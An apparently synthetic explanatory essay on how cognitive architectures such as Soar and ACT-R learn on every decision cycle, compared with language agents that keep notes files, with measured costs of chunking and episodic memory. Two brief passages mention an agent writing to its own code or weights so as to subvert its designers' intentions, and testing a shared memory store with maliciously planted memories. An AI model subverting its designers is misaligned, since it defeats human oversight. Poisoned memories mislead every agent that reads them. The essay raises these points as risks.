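# Learning on every decision cycle in cognitive architectures and language agents

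## What it means for an agent to learn while it works

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. Some agents learn while they work, so their experience on one task changes how they handle later ones. The researchers who built cognitive architectures, a tradition that joins AI to psychology, wanted agents to learn this way and made learning a by-product of ordinary operation. Most language agents, which are programs that call a large language model repeatedly to pursue a task, use a model that doesn't change while it is in use. They partly make up for this by saving text and reading it back later.

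### Cognitive architectures and the decision cycle

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support all of an agent's thinking. Programmers supply some of the agent's knowledge, and the agent learns the rest. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) identifies Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used examples. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that learning in such a system cannot change the modules or the connections between them, so everything an agent learns must be stored in its memories.

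Four of Soar's memories matter here. Working memory holds what the agent currently perceives, its goals, and the intermediate results of its reasoning. Procedural memory holds know-how as if-then rules. Semantic memory holds facts, such as a robot's map of a building, and episodic memory holds the agent's own past, such as where the robot last saw a particular object. A rule in procedural memory fires automatically whenever its conditions match the contents of working memory. To retrieve something from semantic or episodic memory, the agent has to issue a query that partially describes what it wants, and Soar copies the best match into working memory.

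A decision cycle is one pass of perceiving, choosing one action and carrying it out, and it takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human thought. In Soar, the cycle begins with sensory input. Rules then fire in parallel to describe the situation, propose possible actions and rate them, and a fixed procedure picks one action from the ratings. Further rules apply the chosen action, and the last phase sends any commands to the motors or other outputs. When the agent's knowledge does not settle the choice, Soar opens a separate workspace where the agent can reason at more length, for instance by imagining what each action would lead to. If that reasoning produces a result, a mechanism called chunking writes a new rule that gives the same result immediately next time. The Common Model of Cognition, an abstract specification based on similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture called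 Sigma, likewise treats learning as a side effect of acting.

### The loop of a language agent

Suppose a language agent looks after one code repository, the shared store of a software project's files and their history, for 50 days. On day 1 a developer asks it to fix a bug. The program around the model, the harness, combines the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the developer or a request to use a tool. Its first output is a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, adds the result (most of them fail) to the context, and sends the whole text to the model again. After several rounds the agent discovers that the tests work only while Redis, a database program, is running on the same machine, a requirement nobody had written down. The agent starts Redis,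 the tests pass, and the agent ends the loop by sending the developer a message.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt repeats the previous one word for word and adds to the end. Codex also keeps its requests stateless, meaning that each carries everything needed to answer it, so the server need not have kept the previous one. Language models retain nothing between calls, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out while applying Soar's vocabulary to language agents. No step of the loop changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that determine its output. The model can take Redis into account in the tenth round only because the harness has just sent it the earlier rounds, which include Redis.

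Every model has a context window, which limits the combined length of its input and output, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn may fill it. When the conversation passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated text with a shorter version. A detail from earlier in the session may then be lost if the shorter version leaves it out.

### Where the discovery can be kept

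If the finding about Redis stays only in the context, it is lost when the session ends. On day 2 the harness starts a fresh context, the tests fail again, and the agent has to rediscover the cause. With one session a day and tests to run in each, it could make the same discovery 50 times.

The usual remedy is a notes file. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md files, which they can share with a team alongside the code. The model writes the other kind, called auto memory, and one of Anthropic's examples of something to remember is that a project's tests need a local Redis instance. On day 2, the harness loads the notes at the start of the session, so the agent can start Redis before it runs anything. Only the written sentence carries over, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. Anthropic cautions that the model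 treats notes as context and may not follow them, especially when they are vague or contradict one another. At the start of a session, Claude Code also loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index, whichever comes first, and the agent must open more detailed files when it needs them.

Notes can also expire. In *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) announces that its coding assistant's memories expire after 28 days, to keep stale information from piling up, and that the system checks each memory against the current code before using it. Under that rule, the agent would have to capture a memory from day 1 again to have it on day 50. This is a sensible precaution in a codebase that changes every week, but it also makes the agent recapture facts that are still true.

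The third possibility is an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer on continual learning, compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook and says each adapter needs about as much memory as a short iPhone video. The adapter remains after the session as a file of numbers. Any copy of the model with the adapter attached would tend to start Redis first, even if its context didn't mention Redis, and removing the adapter restores the original model. But someone has to turn the discovery into training examples, and one incident doesn't supply many. A developer also can't open the adapter and correct it as she could a line of text.

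The last option is to change the model's main weights. Such a change needs no file or attachment, and it affects everyone who uses the model. For this discovery that is mostly a drawback, because the model would also tend to start Redis in thousands of projects that don't need it. Training on something new also risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Developers therefore make these changes in large batches before they release a model, and praise or correction in a conversation doesn't change the weights.

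Instead of doing any of this, an agent can put the instruction in the project's README file, as a human engineer might. The knowledge is then in the agent's environment, where any later agent or person can find it. Claude Code's auto memory skips whatever the model can work out from the code itself.

### Four questions that often run together

Where a change is stored doesn't determine how often changes happen. The interval can be a token (a word or piece of a word), a step, a task or a day. Soar stores a new episode at the end of every decision, which is learning on every cycle in the strict sense. Chunking is less regular because it happens only when extra reasoning has just produced a result. Designs such as Google's Titans are at the fast end. According to Transformer, a small memory module in Titans changes its own weights when the incoming text is surprising. Fine-tuning, or further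 training of a finished model, is at the slow end, and Sumers and colleagues note that its cost leads researchers to schedule it in advance. Changes can also be frequent without lasting. A language agent's context changes at every step, as often as Soar's episodic memory does, but almost none of the change outlasts the session.

Systems also differ in whether the agent decides what to learn. In Soar, episodic storage and chunking happen automatically, whether or not the agent has any use for the result. Semantic memory has no automatic mechanism, so the agent must choose to store a fact there. Product documentation uses "automatic" differently. Claude Code's "auto memory" is automatic in that the user doesn't have to write anything, but the model selects what to save and in many sessions saves nothing, so by Soar's standard it is deliberate learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark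 for language agents, makes a similar distinction between a tier where preset rules determine what the agent learns and when, and a tier where the agent makes those decisions as it works. It places current systems such as Codex in the first tier, with early signs of the second.

An agent that chooses which notes to keep about the repository can leave out one it later needs. On day 1, the trouble with Redis may look like a quirk of that machine and not worth recording. A system that records every step would have the episode on file anyway, but it would also store a great deal that nobody will want and would have to find the right entry later.

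Finally, a change may serve one agent or many. *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, Microsoft's documentation for a widely used code editor, lists three scopes for memory. User memory applies across a person's projects, repository memory stays with one project, and session memory ends with the conversation. All three are stored on the user's own machine. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a broader system, in which different agents share a store for each repository. If the agent that reviews code learns a project's format for log files, a separate agent can use that knowledge to find the right log while helping a developer with a bug. Sharing increases both the benefit of accurate memories and the harm from false ones. GitHub's engineers named outdated, incorrect and maliciously planted memories as their biggest concern, and tested the system by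 planting memories that contradicted the code.

Changes stored in the same kind of place can differ in how many people they affect. A notes file can belong to one laptop or, through version control, to a whole team. An adapter can serve a single customer. Only a change to the main weights of a shared model necessarily affects all its users.

### What counts as learning

Continual learning means that an agent's experience during deployment changes it in lasting ways. A good continual learner also keeps its earlier abilities. Online learning is a related term for the case where predictions, feedback and updates alternate as experience arrives, with no separate training phase. Neither definition specifies what has to change in the agent, and authors disagree about this.

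An explainer in Transformer treats learning as essentially a model updating its weights. It compares a language model with saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He can check the tattoos, but he has not learned what they tell him. Sumers and colleagues define learning more broadly, as any writing to long-term memory, including changes to stored episodes, facts, the agent's code or the weights.

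*Continual Learning Exam* fits both views into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the model's weights before update $n$, and $s_n$ is everything the agent retains outside them, such as notes and saved skills. The experience available for learning is $e_n$, and $U_n$ is the procedure that turns all three into new weights and a new retained state. With a frozen model, one whose weights do not change while it is in use, the procedure returns $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$, so only the retained state can change. The continual learning benchmark's main tests hold every model's weights fixed, so on the narrow definition none of the models tested can learn.

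The narrow usage comes from early research on continual learning, which studied neural networks trained on one task after another. These networks stored what they learned in their weights, and training on a new task could overwrite what they had learned from earlier ones. This problem was documented in 1989. Agents that save lessons in text and reuse them appeared only from 2023 onwards.

If only changes to weights counted as learning, Soar would not be learning when it stores a new chunk or episode, since these are symbolic structures stored without a neural network. That definition excludes cases the word "learning" was meant to cover. A better argument for a narrow definition is based on how the agent uses the knowledge. A new rule in Soar fires automatically when its conditions hold, much as trained weights shape a model's output without any lookup. A note has no effect until it is in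 the context, where it takes up room and the model may misread or ignore it. In Soar's terms, a notes file is closer to semantic memory, which the agent has to consult, while weights are a kind of procedural memory, which is how Sumers and colleagues classify them. On this reading, the dispute is over whether an agent that can look something up has acquired a skill.

The broad definition needs its own qualification, because an agent's files can persist without improving the agent. *Continual Learning Exam* raises this objection to earlier tests in which files carried over from step to step, since continuity alone does not show that experience has made the agent more capable. If the note about Redis sits in a file that the harness never loads, the agent has in a sense been updated, but it will fail the tests on day 2 as it did on day 1.

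Whether agents learn therefore depends on which definition is used. On day 50, the repository agent has a frozen model and a notes file that it reads every morning. Its weights have not changed since day 1, so given the same text it would behave just as it did then. But it now starts Redis before running the tests, because its notes reflect something that happened seven weeks earlier.

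## Why cognitive architectures put learning in every decision cycle

The case for learning on every decision cycle began as a theory of the mind. Researchers asked what a humanlike mind must contain and built programs to match their answers. These programs learn during every decision cycle, with no separate phase or component for learning. The theory can explain why someone would design an agent this way, but it can't establish that the agent does better work as a result.

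### Five assumptions about learning

John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out the Common Model of Cognition in *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017). Drawing on what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma have in common, they make five assumptions about how humanlike minds learn:

1. An agent can learn everything that its long-term memories hold, both the symbolic content (such as rules and facts) and the numbers attached to it.
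2. Learning happens online and in small increments, as a side effect of performance, and often reverses the flow of information that produced the behaviour.
3. Learning how to act involves at least reinforcement learning, which adjusts how strongly the agent favours an action, and procedural composition, which turns a series of steps into an automatic response.
4. Learning facts involves acquiring them and tuning the numbers attached to them.
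5. More complex learning combines these simple forms.

The attached numbers are metadata, such as a running measure of how recently and how often the agent has used a fact.

The second assumption puts learning into the decision cycle. An agent's work triggers learning, so the agent never has to stop work to learn. The 2017 paper also treats learning over long periods as the accumulation of learning over short ones. A month of experience can change the agent only through what it learned at particular moments in that month, including any when it recalled an old failure and thought it through. The model has no equivalent of a training run, in which developers gather data and then change a network all at once.

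### Why the architects wanted it

Nobody can write down in advance everything a general agent will need to know, and writing even part of it by hand is slow. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in the 1990s, has more than 8,000 rules. Sumers and colleagues give two reasons why cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI. The architectures needed many pre-specified rules, and they only suited domains a programmer could describe in logical terms.

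Learning in every decision cycle also saves time. An agent that has to reason at length about a choice uses many cycles, and if it stored the conclusion only during a nightly training session, it would have to repeat the same reasoning each time the choice came up that day.

The architects had another reason to avoid a separate process that decides when to learn. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* explains that in the Common Model, complex thought comes from long sequences of simple cycles, with no additional modules for planning, language or thinking about one's own thinking. A separate process for deciding when to learn would be an exception to that rule, and it would be hard to build. Judging whether an experience is worth learning from requires knowing what the agent will face later. A new agent would have to learn that first, and something would have to trigger that learning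 too. Automatic learning avoids this regress, but the agent also learns some things that turn out to be useless.

In ACT-R and Soar, an agent's rules cannot read its memory's metadata, such as the record of how often it has used a fact. They can change this record only indirectly, for instance by rehearsing the fact. The comparison of the two architectures suggests that later versions might let an agent read the record, perhaps as a sign of how far to trust a memory. It expresses more doubt about letting the agent write to the record, since that would interfere with the processes that maintain it. By contrast, a language agent that maintains its own notes file can rewrite any line.

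### One decision in Soar, step by step

In this invented example, a robot has to deliver a parcel to an office and has stopped in a hallway with two doors. Each step in the example follows Laird's account of Soar.

Perception puts the hallway, the doors and the parcel into working memory. Rules fire in parallel and propose two actions, going through the left door or the right one. Soar has no rule for choosing between them, so it registers a tie and opens a separate workspace called a substate. Reasoning in the substate takes several decision cycles.

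In the substate, the robot queries semantic memory for its map of the building. This retrieval is the first learning event. Soar updates the map entry's activation, a measure of how recently and often the entry has been used, so the robot will retrieve it more readily next time.

The robot then imagines going through each door, finds that the left one leads to the office, and creates a preference for it. Because this preference settles the original choice, it counts as a result and triggers the second learning event, chunking. Soar works backwards from the preference through the rules that produced it, keeping as conditions any tests of the original situation, such as the parcel's destination. If a rule tested something that existed only in the substate, such as the imagined room beyond the door, Soar traces back further until only features of the original situation remain. It then writes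 a new rule to prefer the left door when the robot is in this hallway with a parcel for that office. Soar adds the rule to procedural memory immediately. It makes its decision, deletes the substate and sends the command to move.

The third kind of learning adjusts preferences among actions. Some rules give an action a numerical rating, which is the reward it is expected to bring. The robot chose the left door without using such ratings, so Soar has nothing to adjust yet. But suppose its next choice, between crossing the room quickly and crossing it slowly, depends only on ratings. Once the robot has acted, Soar adjusts the rules that rated the chosen action, using any reward just received and the rating of the action it selects next. A good rating later in the route therefore raises the ratings of the steps that led to it, even if those steps brought no reward. Soar uses these ratings only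 when its other preferences leave the choice open, so a rule against collisions still applies however much reward the robot has earned by hurrying.

At the end of the decision, Soar stores a snapshot of working memory, called an episode. To save space, it records only what has changed since the last episode. The snapshot also leaves out substates, so the robot can later recall that it stood in the hallway and took the left door, but not that it imagined both rooms first. Chunking has kept the conclusion of that reasoning without the steps.

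When the robot is next in the hallway with a parcel for the same office, its new rule fires at once. There is no tie to resolve, so Soar opens no substate and creates no new rule, but it still stores an episode. Storing and searching what Soar learns takes computing time, as does the analysis that produces each new rule.

### How ACT-R differs

ACT-R shares the Common Model's assumptions but applies them differently, as the comparison of the two architectures sets out:

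| What the agent learns | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | When reasoning in a substate yields a result | When two rules fire one after the other |
| Preferences among actions | After each action that rules have rated with a number | When a reward arrives, for every rule that has fired since the last reward |
| Facts | Only when the agent deliberately stores one | Whenever the agent clears a buffer, one of the few slots that make up its working memory |
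| Experiences | At the end of every decision | No direct equivalent |

Suppose an ACT-R agent is learning to add. One rule requests the sum of three and four from memory, and the next writes down the answer, seven. ACT-R merges the two into a single rule that writes seven as soon as the agent sees the problem, without retrieving the sum from memory. But the merged rule starts with too low a rating to be chosen over the original pair. Each time the agent works through the same problem, ACT-R recreates the merged rule and raises its rating, until the agent uses it instead of the original two.

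A Soar rule, by contrast, takes effect the first time the agent learns it. This difference seems to come from what each architecture is for. ACT-R is mainly meant to model people, who need practice, while Soar is mainly meant to build capable agents. When researchers wanted Soar to match how people acquire skills, they had to modify it so that a rule took effect only after the agent had learned it several times.

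ACT-R's delay also prevents a rule learned from a one-off coincidence from affecting behaviour, because the rule stays in memory with a low rating. An agent can therefore learn on every cycle without acting on everything it learns. A designer could apply the same approach to text notes as easily as to rules.

Both architectures also restrict learning when results are unpredictable. Soar does not create a rule from reasoning in which numeric preferences settled a choice, because the same reasoning might produce a different result next time. ACT-R merges rules only where the combined result is predictable. Laird plans to relax Soar's restriction by allowing such rules once the agent has enough experience that they are very likely to be correct.

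### When the agent chooses to learn

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* borrowed Soar's memories and decision cycle but made learning an action the agent selects. Sumers and colleagues divide an agent's actions into external ones, which affect the world, and three kinds of internal action: retrieving from long-term memory, reasoning about the contents of working memory, and learning. In each cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose and compare candidate actions, then carries out one, which either affects the world or writes to memory.

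Learning therefore competes with the agent's other possible actions. An agent that uses a cycle to write a note can't use that cycle to work on the user's request, whereas Soar's snapshot doesn't take up one of the robot's turns. An agent of this kind may also have no learning actions. Of five language agents that Sumers and colleagues fit into their framework, only two have them: Voyager, which plays Minecraft and saves working code as reusable skills, and Generative Agents, a simulation whose characters store events and draw conclusions from them.

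A language agent can choose how it learns. It can save an episode, a fact, a prompt or a piece of code, and Sumers and colleagues point out that storing a sentence is quicker and uses fewer resources than changing weights. The agent can also save a lesson from an experience rather than the experience itself. Their example is Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews a failed attempt and records a conclusion such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". A Soar episode of the same failure would hold everything the agent saw at the time but no conclusion, because episodic memory cannot generalise.

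When learning is automatic, the agent doesn't have to remember to save its experiences. Saving takes effort during the current task but only helps with later ones, so an agent judged only on its current task has little reason to do it. The value of an experience also often becomes clear only afterwards, so the agent needs to record it before knowing how it will be used. This applies to several of Laird's examples of uses for episodic memory: recalling objects that are now out of sight, replaying a sequence of events to find out what went wrong, and reviewing past behaviour to make better choices.

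The disadvantage is that the architecture doesn't check whether what it stores is true or worth keeping. A patrolling robot stores one empty corridor after another. Laird says the latest version of chunking produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, so if that reasoning is wrong, the rule is wrong too. A rule can also outlive the facts behind it. If builders block the left door and the robot corrects its map, the rule from the hallway can go on favouring that door, because the robot now applies the rule without checking the map.

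Before storing an episode, a Soar agent can control which parts of a situation to include, and it usually leaves out rapidly changing sensor readings. After storage, activation favours memories that have proved useful, and Soar can forget learned rules that the agent rarely uses. A language agent could follow the same pattern by having its harness log every session in full and using the model only to select what to read back.

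Letting an agent choose what to learn adds a risk when it can change how it acts. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory, meaning an agent's code or weights, much riskier than storing facts or episodes, because it can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. Soar routinely writes to procedural memory through chunking, but it is protected because each new rule only restates a conclusion the agent has already reached.

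### How far language agents have adopted these mechanisms

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten cognitive architectures with eight general frameworks for running language agents and 42 more specialised systems, as the literature stood on 26 July 2026. For each historical mechanism they looked for the modern system that implements it most deeply, and graded the depth from D0 to D4. For the agent that found its tests needed Redis, the grades might look like this:

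| Grade | What the system must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The product advertises "memory" |
| D1 | An operation with a similar role | The agent can call a tool that saves a note |
| D2 | Explicit records and components | The notes have an entry for required services, which lists Redis |
| D3 | A trigger that carries out the action | The harness reads the entry and starts Redis before each test run |
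| D4 | Experience that changes later control | After several failures of this kind, the harness changes which services it checks first |

Storing text does not reach D4 unless it changes how the system makes later decisions. Fan and Lan express the requirement as a formula:

$$\theta_{t+1} = L(\theta_t, x_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the running system at step $t$, including its memory, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $o_{t+1}$ is the outcome it observes. $L$ is the learning procedure, and $\theta$ is whatever governs later control, which includes the model's weights but also, for example, the policy that selects which memories enter the context. A new note changes $x$, but D4 requires a change in $\theta$. This is stricter than the test in *Continual Learning Exam*, whose formula counts any change in what the agent retains as an update. Fan and Lan's reason for the stricter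 test is that a note, unlike a Soar rule, cannot control behavior on its own.

The line is harder to draw in practice. Fan and Lan grade a stored reflection D1 or D2 when it is merely available to a later prompt, but they give Reflexion D4 for one narrow function because feedback changes what the agent does on its next attempt. Reflexion's lessons and the note about Redis are both text that the model reads. If the harness always loads the note and the agent then always starts Redis first, the note seems to deserve D4 as much as Reflexion does. The grade depends on evidence about later behaviour, which descriptions of how a system works often don't include.

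D4 also doesn't measure how often a system learns, so a system can earn this top grade without ever learning while performing tasks. Fan and Lan award it to ADAS and AFlow, which use test results to search for better agent designs, but they note that this adaptation takes place at design time.

Soar identifies what kind of knowledge is missing, works on the problem in a protected workspace, returns a result, and stores that result with the conditions under which it holds. Fan and Lan found no language agent that does this whole sequence, though some do parts of it. PALADIN classifies tool errors and chooses a matching recovery. Shepherd can rewind a run, branch from an earlier point and replay it. Reflexion and AgentHER use failed attempts to improve later ones. Fan and Lan first identified six such gaps, but dropped one during the review after finding that a system called GraSP already combined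 all the relevant parts.

The grades are provisional. A single coder assigned them, and although Fan and Lan plan for a second author to regrade every D3 and D4 independently, they report no measure of agreement between coders. Each grade reflects the deepest example their search found, so it doesn't indicate how common a mechanism is. Fan and Lan don't claim that the older mechanisms would improve performance, and they acknowledge that a mechanism useful for modelling cognition may be unnecessary overhead in an engineered system.

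### How much the theory can support

The Common Model describes humanlike minds, and people learn under constraints that software doesn't share. A person can't stop for two months of retraining, copy a colleague's memories or restore an earlier state of their own mind. Learning a little at a time may be the best option for people but a poor one for a program that developers can retrain and copy. The argument applies to language agents only if their work places similar demands on them. That is more plausible for an agent that runs unattended for weeks in a changing environment than for one that answers separate requests.

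The architectures also fall short of the assumptions. The Common Model extends learning to perception and movement, but existing programs only partly implement these kinds of learning. Laird reports that Soar has no built-in way to learn perceptual categories and that its memory for images is still experimental. He says it also lacks automatic learning of facts and the ability to learn to predict the effects of its own actions. He rates Soar "partial" on learning from experience, which Allen Newell, who developed Soar with Laird and Rosenbloom, had rated "yes" in 1990. Laird explains that Soar agents learn only if their designers plan for it, and that they don't pick up new tasks from scratch. Rosie, a Soar agent that takes instruction in ordinary language, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, but he says it makes little further progress without close human guidance.

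The research version of a Soar agent that played the bluffing game Liar's Dice used reinforcement learning to improve, but a version without learning was available as an iPhone app for many years. Laird doesn't explain why learning was left out. One game is limited evidence, but it shows that a Soar agent can be useful as a product without learning from its users.

Agreement among the three architectures is weaker support than it appears because their designs are not fully independent. Rosenbloom worked on Soar before he developed Sigma, and Soar took its method of calculating activation from ACT-R. Even if three groups had reached the same design independently, their agreement would show that it suits what they were trying to describe, but not whether it makes an agent more successful.

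Fan and Lan outline an experiment that could address this. Researchers would keep the model, prompt, tools, environment and budget the same, and compare a complete system with versions that each lack one part. One version would keep records but not let them affect the agent's actions. Another would let the agent act on its records but not learn from the outcome, so comparing it with the complete system would isolate what learning adds. Fan and Lan offer this as a template for future studies and report no results from it.

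## Measured costs of continuous learning in long-running Soar agents

An agent that learns on every cycle has more knowledge to search on each later cycle. A new rule saves time when it applies, because the agent no longer has to reason its way to the conclusion, but Soar also has to check the rule on every cycle when it doesn't apply. The utility problem occurs when searching learned knowledge takes more time than the knowledge saves. Steven Minton identified it in 1988 while working on PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learned rules for guiding its own search. Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, cite systems that slowed down after as few as 9, 20, 52 or 100 problems. An agent that works continuously for weeks would pass those numbers early, so Soar's researchers set out to measure which processes took the time.

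### When one rule is expensive

Suppose a delivery robot has learned a rule that applies when a path of ten corridors connects its position to its destination, and each corridor ends at a junction with three more. Soar checks the rule by extending partial matches one condition at a time. Three corridors could satisfy the first condition, nine pairs the first two, and by the tenth condition Soar is tracking $3^{10}$, or 59,049, partial matches. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, use a smaller example of the same kind, with paths two links long. They found that Soar spends roughly the same time on each partial match, so the number of partial matches is a good guide to matching time. In the worst case the matching is NP-hard, which means that no known method can keep the time from growing exponentially as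 rules get longer.

The reasoning that produced the rule may have taken much less computation than matching it does. While working out its route, the robot could use its knowledge of the building to ignore most of the corridors. Matching runs a fixed procedure to completion, and neither that knowledge nor anything else the agent learns can shorten it. Chunking, the mechanism that turns finished reasoning into a new rule, can therefore replace a short guided search with a long unguided one.

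To measure the damage, Tambe and colleagues separated two effects of learning. Chunking reduces the number of actions an agent needs for a task, but it can lengthen the time Soar takes over each action. Apart from rounding, the two ratios multiply to give the overall change in matching time:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{actions before}}{\text{actions after}} \times \frac{\text{time per action before}}{\text{time per action after}}$$

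They ran eight tasks, mostly small puzzles, before and after chunking. A value below 1 is a slowdown.

| Task | Rules learned | Overall speedup | Ratio of actions | Ratio of time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 0.25 | 6.59 | 0.04 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 0.32 | 5.21 | 0.06 |
| Grid | 14 | 0.85 | 13.54 | 0.06 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 0.99 | 6.53 | 0.15 |
| Farmer | 14 | 5.04 | 11.09 | 0.45 |
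| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 5.16 | 6.20 | 0.83 |
| Water jug | 11 | 5.22 | 9.13 | 0.57 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 10.27 | 11.59 | 0.89 |

Learning cut the number of actions by at least a factor of five in every task. On the magic square, however, each action took about 25 times as long after learning, and the agent was four times slower overall than before. Only five new rules caused this slowdown, so it came from the individual rules and had little to do with their number.

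Such rules were uncommon. Tambe and colleagues found them in only these four tasks out of several dozen in the history of the Soar project, and they describe the other four tasks as typical. But an agent that writes its own rules for months may eventually write one that is slow to match, with nobody there to review it. A programmer can notice the delay from a hand-written rule and restructure the task, whereas chunking is automatic and Soar cannot inspect its own rules.

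Other researchers had tried to estimate how much each rule would help and how much it would slow the agent, and to keep only the worthwhile ones. Tambe and colleagues instead restricted the language in which programmers describe tasks to Soar, which ruled out the representations that lead to rules that are slow to match. In the restricted language, the computation needed to match a learned rule has a linear bound. They called their aim the "safety of chunking", a guarantee that learning will not make the agent slower. The restriction makes some tasks more awkward to describe, and the guarantee covers only the computation a rule needs, not whether the rule is useful.

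### From ten thousand rules to a million

A large number of rules might slow an agent down even if each one takes little computation. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) tested this in *Learning 10,000 Chunks* with Dispatcher-Soar, which routes messages through a fictional organisation of 61 people. A typical request is to reach everyone involved in marketing for a certain project. The agent has to query an external database to find out who they are, then work out who can pass the message to whom.

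Dispatcher-Soar started with 1,819 hand-written rules and solved 200 randomly generated problems in turn, keeping everything it learned. It took 3,143 decision cycles to solve the first problem and learned 556 rules while doing so. By the end it had learned 10,112 rules, which Doorenbos and colleagues called by far the most any AI system had learned. About 30 per cent of them helped it choose between methods, 32 per cent helped it carry out steps, and the other 38 per cent recorded answers from the database. The agent solved 42 of the 200 problems without consulting the database.

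The Soar agent learned one rule every 6.3 cycles on average, and the rate hardly changed over about 65,000 cycles. At that rate, an agent running at 20 cycles a second, the speed used in models of human thought, would learn 100,000 rules in under nine hours. If checking one irrelevant rule took half a microsecond, checking 100,000 of them would take 50 milliseconds, which is the whole decision cycle, and leave the agent no time to perceive or act.

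The network that Soar uses for matching grew eightfold, but the number of partial matches per cycle did not rise. The time per cycle rose by 0.47 seconds over 10,000 rules, from 1.28 to 1.75 seconds, and Doorenbos and colleagues could not explain why. This increase works out to 47 microseconds per rule on a workstation of the time. Even before it had learned anything, the agent was about 25 times too slow for a 50-millisecond cycle.

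The learning still saved more time than it added. Doorenbos and colleagues held back ten further problems and ran the agent on them repeatedly, each time starting with the rules learned from a larger share of the 200. With all the rules, it needed a seventh as many cycles as with none. If those cycles were longer by the same proportion as the others, the agent was still about five times faster overall. Most of the gain came from the early problems, but later ones still helped. The improvement followed a power law, the pattern psychologists find when people practise a skill.

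The flat curve for matching effort did not generalize. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, Doorenbos (1993) expanded Dispatcher-Soar to 113,938 rules and examined other large systems. He found that the standard matching methods scaled badly, partly because each change to working memory affected more rules as the total grew. In his thesis, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995), he reports that matching effort with the best existing methods rose in direct proportion to the number of rules in every system he tested.

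Soar's matching method, Rete, already avoided much repeated work by arranging the conditions of all the rules in a network and keeping partial matches from one cycle to the next, so that it only had to process changes. Rules that begin with the same conditions share part of the network, which matters more as rules accumulate. But suppose 10,000 rules mention a parcel's destination, and nearly all of them also require the robot to be in some other building. When the destination changes, Rete visits the parts of the network for all 10,000, but at nearly all of them no earlier condition holds, so there is nothing to combine. These visits create no partial matches, which probably explains how Dispatcher-Soar could slow down in 1992 while its count of partial matches stayed level.

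Doorenbos's remedy, called unlinking, disconnects a node in the network while one of its two inputs is empty and reconnects it when something arrives at that input. His first version did this on one side only, and two of his systems could then learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* added the other side. The two kinds of unlinking can interfere, because a node cut off from both inputs would never be reconnected when it had something to match, so the combined method needs a scheme for deciding which link to cut. With the combined method, five of seven systems passed 100,000 rules without a significant rise in matching time. In the thesis, the improved method ran about a hundred times faster than Rete at that size. In the half-microsecond example, a hundredfold speedup would cut the time spent on 100,000 irrelevant rules from 50 milliseconds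 to half a millisecond. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later study of rules that are slow to match, attributes the ability to learn over a million rules to shared conditions and the removal of irrelevant matching.

Doorenbos acknowledged that single rules could still take a lot of computation to match, and that he had scaled up the number of rules but not the amount of data in working memory. Kennedy and De Jong object that extra rules can also give an agent more options to consider at each choice, which faster matching does not reduce. The million-rule result therefore shows that Soar can find the relevant rules in time, but an agent may still be worse off with the extra rules.

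### Storing and searching every episode

Episodic memory grows even faster than the rules because Soar stores an episode at the end of every decision. At 20 decisions a second, it stores 1,728,000 episodes a day. If working memory held 1,000 facts and Soar copied all of them into each episode, it would write over 1.7 billion entries a day.

*Algorithms for Scaling in a General Episodic Memory* (Derbinsky, Li and Laird, 2012) explains how Soar avoids this. Most facts stay the same from one moment to the next, so Soar records when each one entered working memory and when it left. If a robot carries a parcel from episode 4,200 to episode 9,100, one interval covers all 4,900 episodes. The same kinds of fact also tend to recur, so Soar keeps one graph of every distinct fact it has stored and attaches the intervals to it.

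To remember an episode, the agent builds a cue, which is a partial description of it. According to the Soar manual, the search is like looking for a nearest neighbour, and any episode that contains at least one element of the cue is a candidate. By default, according to the manual, a candidate's score is the number of cue elements it contains, and the most recent episode wins a tie. If the cue describes a hallway, a parcel and a blue door, an episode with the hallway and the parcel beats one with only the door. A rule with the same three conditions wouldn't fire in either situation, because a rule needs all of its conditions to hold. Since episodic memory accepts partial matches, Soar can't discard an episode as soon as one element is missing, and it will return a poor match if it has nothing better.

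To find the past episode that best matches a cue, Soar goes through the recorded changes that concern the cue rather than rebuilding every episode to score it. Retrieval time therefore depends on how many relevant changes there have been and how far back the best match is. In the worst case, it still grows in proportion to the number of changes the agent has experienced.

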